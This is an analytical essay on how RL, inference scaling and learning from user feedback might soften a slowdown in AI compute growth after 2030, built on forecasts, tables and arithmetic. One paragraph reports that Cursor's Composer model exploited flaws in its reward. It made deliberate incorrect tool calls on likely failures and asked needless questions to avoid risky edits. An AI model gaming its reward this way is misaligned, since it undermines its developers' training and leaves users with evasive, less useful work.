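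Epoch AI illustrates how quickly the two companies could use up this room. If they start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they could keep quadrupling only if total production did too. Even with better chips, capital spending on AI would then have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

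## Whether these methods would soften a slowdown after 2030

Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the global supply. If that supply grows much more slowly after about 2030 because investors stop raising their spending every year, whether RL and inference could keep models improving would depend on how much they can do with slower growth in chips.

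### How quickly compute growth might fall

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, compared the chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with those planned for OpenAI's Abilene site in 2026. He found that the computing power of the largest training systems was rising about 3.55 times a year. Most of that growth came from bigger budgets, because computing power per dollar improves only about 1.4 times a year. At the same pace, one training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov doubts that anyone would pay $770 billion unless AI had become far more profitable. If budgets stopped rising, growth would fall to 1.4 times a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase he expects between 2022 and 2028 would take until about 2050.

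One commenter thought this too pessimistic. He expected chip production to keep growing about 1.3 times a year and the chips to improve 1.2 times a year, for combined growth of 1.56 times a year. The same 2,000-fold increase would then take about 17 years instead of 22. Lower profit margins at Nvidia would also shorten the time, but Nesov calculated that even a 60% cut in cost would save less than three years.

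Growth in compute may also slow because larger projects take longer. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a data centre takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year between planning a model and releasing it, so investors wait longer to learn whether the last increase paid off. OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 if its recent trend had continued, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035. Epoch AI says the delay could be smaller, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

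### How large a pretraining run could be in 2031

Nesov's *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) estimates the largest pretraining run a single company could manage each year:

| Year of model | Power used for pretraining | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 gigawatts | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2027 | 1 gigawatt | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2028 | 3 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 2029 | 5 gigawatts | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
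| 2030 | 7 gigawatts | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 2031 | 11 gigawatts | 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

For the last row, he assumes that the company has 40 gigawatts at the end of 2030 and uses 11 of them for one three-month run. Each gigawatt powers 450,000 processors of a type Nvidia has not yet released, and they reach 40% of their peak speed at 8-bit precision:

11 × 450,000 × 1.4 × 10¹⁶ per second × 40% × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

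That is about 440 times the estimate for Grok 4. Compute growth in the table already slows, from almost fourfold a year between 2026 and 2028 to about 2.2-fold a year between 2028 and 2031.

The 40 gigawatts come from Nesov's extrapolation of a SemiAnalysis estimate of global compute, and his forecasts have changed a lot. In May 2025 he expected enough compute for a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, three times his present figure for that year. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that chip supply would allow a run of between 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2030, which puts Nesov's 2030 figure at the bottom of the range.

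Nesov expects developers to run short of training text. He assumes that the 2031 model will use one in 30 of its parameters for each token. Such a model would ideally have 12 trillion active parameters and train on 3,000 trillion tokens, but he thinks only about 200 trillion different tokens will be available, a fifteenth as many. He makes up for the shortfall in equal parts by giving the model 3.9 times as many parameters and training it on the same data 3.9 times. In an earlier post, he cited a study in which training on the same text about five times was almost as good as training on new text. A commenter pointed out that the study used datasets of less than a trillion tokens, and that larger collections may already repeat the same ideas in different words.

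A run of this size is therefore plausible if spending holds up, but it would probably improve a model less than a run with the same compute and enough new text.

### How much developers could gain by moving chips around

Pretraining, RL and inference all use the same stock of chips. If each keeps its share, the compute for each grows at the same rate as the stock. Shifting chips to one use gives it a one-time increase and leaves fewer for the others, but it can't restore the old rate of growth.

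Suppose training, including RL, has 40% of the stock. That share is an assumption chosen for the calculation. If developers gave training everything, it would have

1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times as much compute

At growth of 3 times a year, the stock would provide that increase anyway in about ten months. After the move, training could grow no faster than the stock. A different starting share changes the size of the gain:

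| Share before the move | Largest possible increase | Equivalent growth at 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 25 months |
| 20% | 5 times | 18 months |
| 40% | 2.5 times | 10 months |
| 67% | 1.5 times | 4 months |

The bottom row matches a split that Ord suggested in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), with pretraining, RL and inference in the ratio 3:1:2. The top row is closer to the case of final training runs, which took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. Epoch AI expected that shifting more compute to final training runs could keep them growing fivefold a year for only one or two more years after total compute slowed. A tenfold increase at that pace takes 17 months, which is consistent with that estimate. But developers would be taking that compute from the experiments they use to find better methods.

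If the stock grew by a factor of only 1.4 a year, the same 2.5-fold increase would equal 2.7 years of growth. The move would look more valuable only because the stock was growing so slowly. The developer would also give up its revenue from customers, just when investors had become cautious.

### What a slowly growing stock can still do

Chips continue to accumulate even when annual spending is flat, because last year's chips still work. Suppose the stock triples in 2030, so that two-thirds of it is new, and spending then stays at the 2030 level. With the stock at the end of 2030 set to 100, and no chips retired, it grows like this:

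| End of year | Chips stop improving | Chips improve 1.4 times a year per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 167 | 193 |
| 2032 | 233 | 324 |
| 2033 | 300 | 507 |
| 2035 | 433 | 1,122 |

With improving chips, the stock still grows elevenfold in five years, compared with 243-fold if it had kept tripling every year. Its annual growth falls from 1.9 times in the first year to under 1.5 times in the fifth. Nesov's figure of 1.4 describes a new training system bought at a fixed price, so it understates growth in the first years for a developer that can also use its older chips. Retiring worn-out chips would reduce the totals in the table.

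Josh You, writing for Epoch AI, sees no reason to expect progress to stop in 2029. He argues that companies would still get better chips, and that they could continue research and train new models even with a fixed amount of compute. His argument doesn't rule out much slower progress.

Developers can also concentrate inference on a few valuable problems. If a company reserved 1% of its inference compute for one question in a million, each of those questions would get 10,000 times the usual amount. At the earlier rate, where 32 times more inference is equivalent to ten times more training, this would match a training run about 450 times larger. That is an upper bound, because gains rarely continue across such a large increase in inference. Ord points out that on METR's tasks, each model's time horizon eventually levels off as it uses more compute.

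Gundlach and colleagues attributed about a threefold yearly fall in inference costs to better models and software, excluding the effects of better chips and competition. If that continued, a fixed set of chips could do about three times as much work of a given quality each year as the year before. The savings would probably shrink if training slowed, though, since some of them come from distilling stronger models.

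RL can also improve an existing base model. Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Cursor* that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, built its Composer 2.5 model from the same openly available checkpoint as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The company credited the improvement over Composer 2 to larger-scale training, more advanced RL environments and new training methods. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 64.3% for GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. In another comparison, Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task and Opus 4.7 cost $4.14.

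Cursor's Composer shows that a company can get close to the best coding models without paying for a pretraining run. It is weaker evidence that the best models could keep improving this way, because Cursor was catching up to other models in a single field and measured its progress on a test it had designed. Cursor has also begun to train models from scratch.

### Learning from users

Serving customers produces something close to RL rollouts. A model attempts a real task, and the customer keeps the result, corrects it or complains. A developer who could train on these attempts would not have to generate new ones. This could save a lot of chip time, since generation often takes at least half the chip time of an RL step.

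*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that developers discard most of this experience. They usually can't access the customer's computer to see what happened, and customers rarely provide a score. Most customers also ask for something only once, so GRPO has no group of attempts to compare. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system designed for this situation. It learns from single attempts and loads the updated parameters while the model stays in service.

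Cursor already trains its Composer model on user interactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that turns billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards, updates the model, checks it for regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a lot of data.

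Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor at first discarded attempts that included an incorrect tool call, so the model learned to make one on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking unnecessary questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose such tricks sooner than a simulated test would, but they expect feedback to become rarer as agents work for hours before anyone checks the result.

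Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent Cloud report a larger gain in *Echo*. They trained a code-completion model to copy what programmers finally wrote after seeing its suggestion, which is closer to imitation than to RL. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and was still rising as the researchers added data. Part of the gain may come from more convenient suggestions, because another model first cut the programmers' code into short pieces that a user could check in seconds.

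*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses ordinary conversations instead. The method compares a model's reply with the reply it would have given if it had seen the user's next message, then trains the model to reply more like the second. This improved instruction following without making the model worse at other things.

These results make learning from deployment a credible source of further progress, especially since deployment provides real tasks and feedback that more chips can't provide. None of them shows a large model gaining major new abilities this way, or improving steadily for several years. They suggest that learning from deployment could bring small, frequent improvements to products with many users.

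### Why the softening may be limited

RL's best period depended on starting with very little compute. In February 2026, Ord thought that developers could increase RL compute about tenfold before it equalled pretraining. He thought they could then increase it tenfold again, because GPT-4.5 had shown that a run ten times the size was feasible. At fivefold growth a year, both increases would take under three years. RL would therefore be one of the largest uses of compute by 2030, and another tenfold increase would require the total stock of compute to grow. That would take about two years if the stock tripled each year, and almost seven if it grew by 40% a year.

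Inference has a similar problem. Each tenfold increase in compute brings roughly the same gain, so progress from longer thinking slows when compute grows more slowly. On OpenAI's chart for o1, ten times more inference compute added about 30 percentage points on AIME. While that trend lasted, the score would rise by about 14 points a year if the compute available for each question tripled annually, but by about 4 if it grew by a factor of 1.4.

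More customers would make this worse. If the stock of compute grew by 40% in a year and the number of questions doubled, the average question would get 30% less compute. Using less compute per token could make up for that, but the developer would then be using the savings to serve more people rather than to give better answers.

### When a slowdown might become visible

Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+" and little in 2026. He expects diminishing returns to slow progress even while compute is still growing fast. He thinks that scaling, which has driven much of the progress since 2020, will become about half as important. He also suspects that benchmarks understate the problem, because developers concentrate RL on the tasks that are easiest to check. New methods could still arrive in time, which he compares to the way successive technologies sustained Moore's law. The steady rise in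 ECI scores through 2026 is consistent with his forecast but doesn't test it.

You's concern is the supply of chips once OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer grow faster than the industry, which he thinks could happen within a few years. Ord's slowdown could therefore come before You's, or a new method could prevent Ord's without affecting You's.

A slowdown in compute growth may take a while to show up in models. A commenter on Nesov's 2025 post estimated that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers would still be learning to use the chips they had just bought. The commenter also estimated that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, but called this a low-confidence guess.

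### What would make the softening large or small

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a simple model of how a slowdown in compute growth would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete. In the model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and finding better algorithms takes compute for experiments. Slower compute growth therefore slows the growth of both factors, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Including the number of researchers changes the reduction only from 50% to about 45%.

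Under OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model projects that an AI with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One with an 80% chance would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

Their test of the model used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which predate large-scale reasoning training at their developers, so it provides little evidence about what RL might change. Epoch AI found that reasoning models progressed faster without a matching speedup in the growth of training compute. This is the best historical evidence that a new method can speed up progress by itself. However, that speedup came when RL still used little compute, and developers would need another such method around 2030.

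The model also helps show what the outcome depends on. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms, including RL methods, have become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with an uncertainty range of roughly 2 to 37. The table below combines their central figure with Nesov's fall in compute growth from 3.55 times a year to 1.4 times. It counts better ways of doing RL or using thinking time as software progress.

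| Software progress after compute slows | Overall progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Slows as much as compute | 27% |
| Half as fast | 38% |
| Same speed | 63% |
| Twice as fast | 113% |

These methods would therefore soften a slowdown substantially only if software progress continues without rapidly growing compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a reason to doubt that it would, because many improvements help mainly at larger scales. When compute was held fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the time for algorithms to double in efficiency rose from about 8 months to about 13. Even that slower progress came almost entirely from one change, the move to the transformer design that language models now use. This evidence covers very small training runs, but it makes the second row more plausible than the third.

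Automated research could push progress the other way. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a standard economic formula in which research needs both labour and compute, and neither can fully replace the other. With one commonly discussed setting and compute held fixed, unlimited AI researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30 times. If the two inputs have equal weight, the formula is

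speed = (0.5 + 0.5 × labour^−0.2)^−5

Under this assumption, doubling the speed takes about 4.5 times as much research labour, and a fivefold increase takes about 54 times as much. The assumption is disputed, and a more pessimistic one would lower the maximum speedup. AI systems doing research also need the same chips as developers' other work, so developers could run enough of them only if each needed much less compute.
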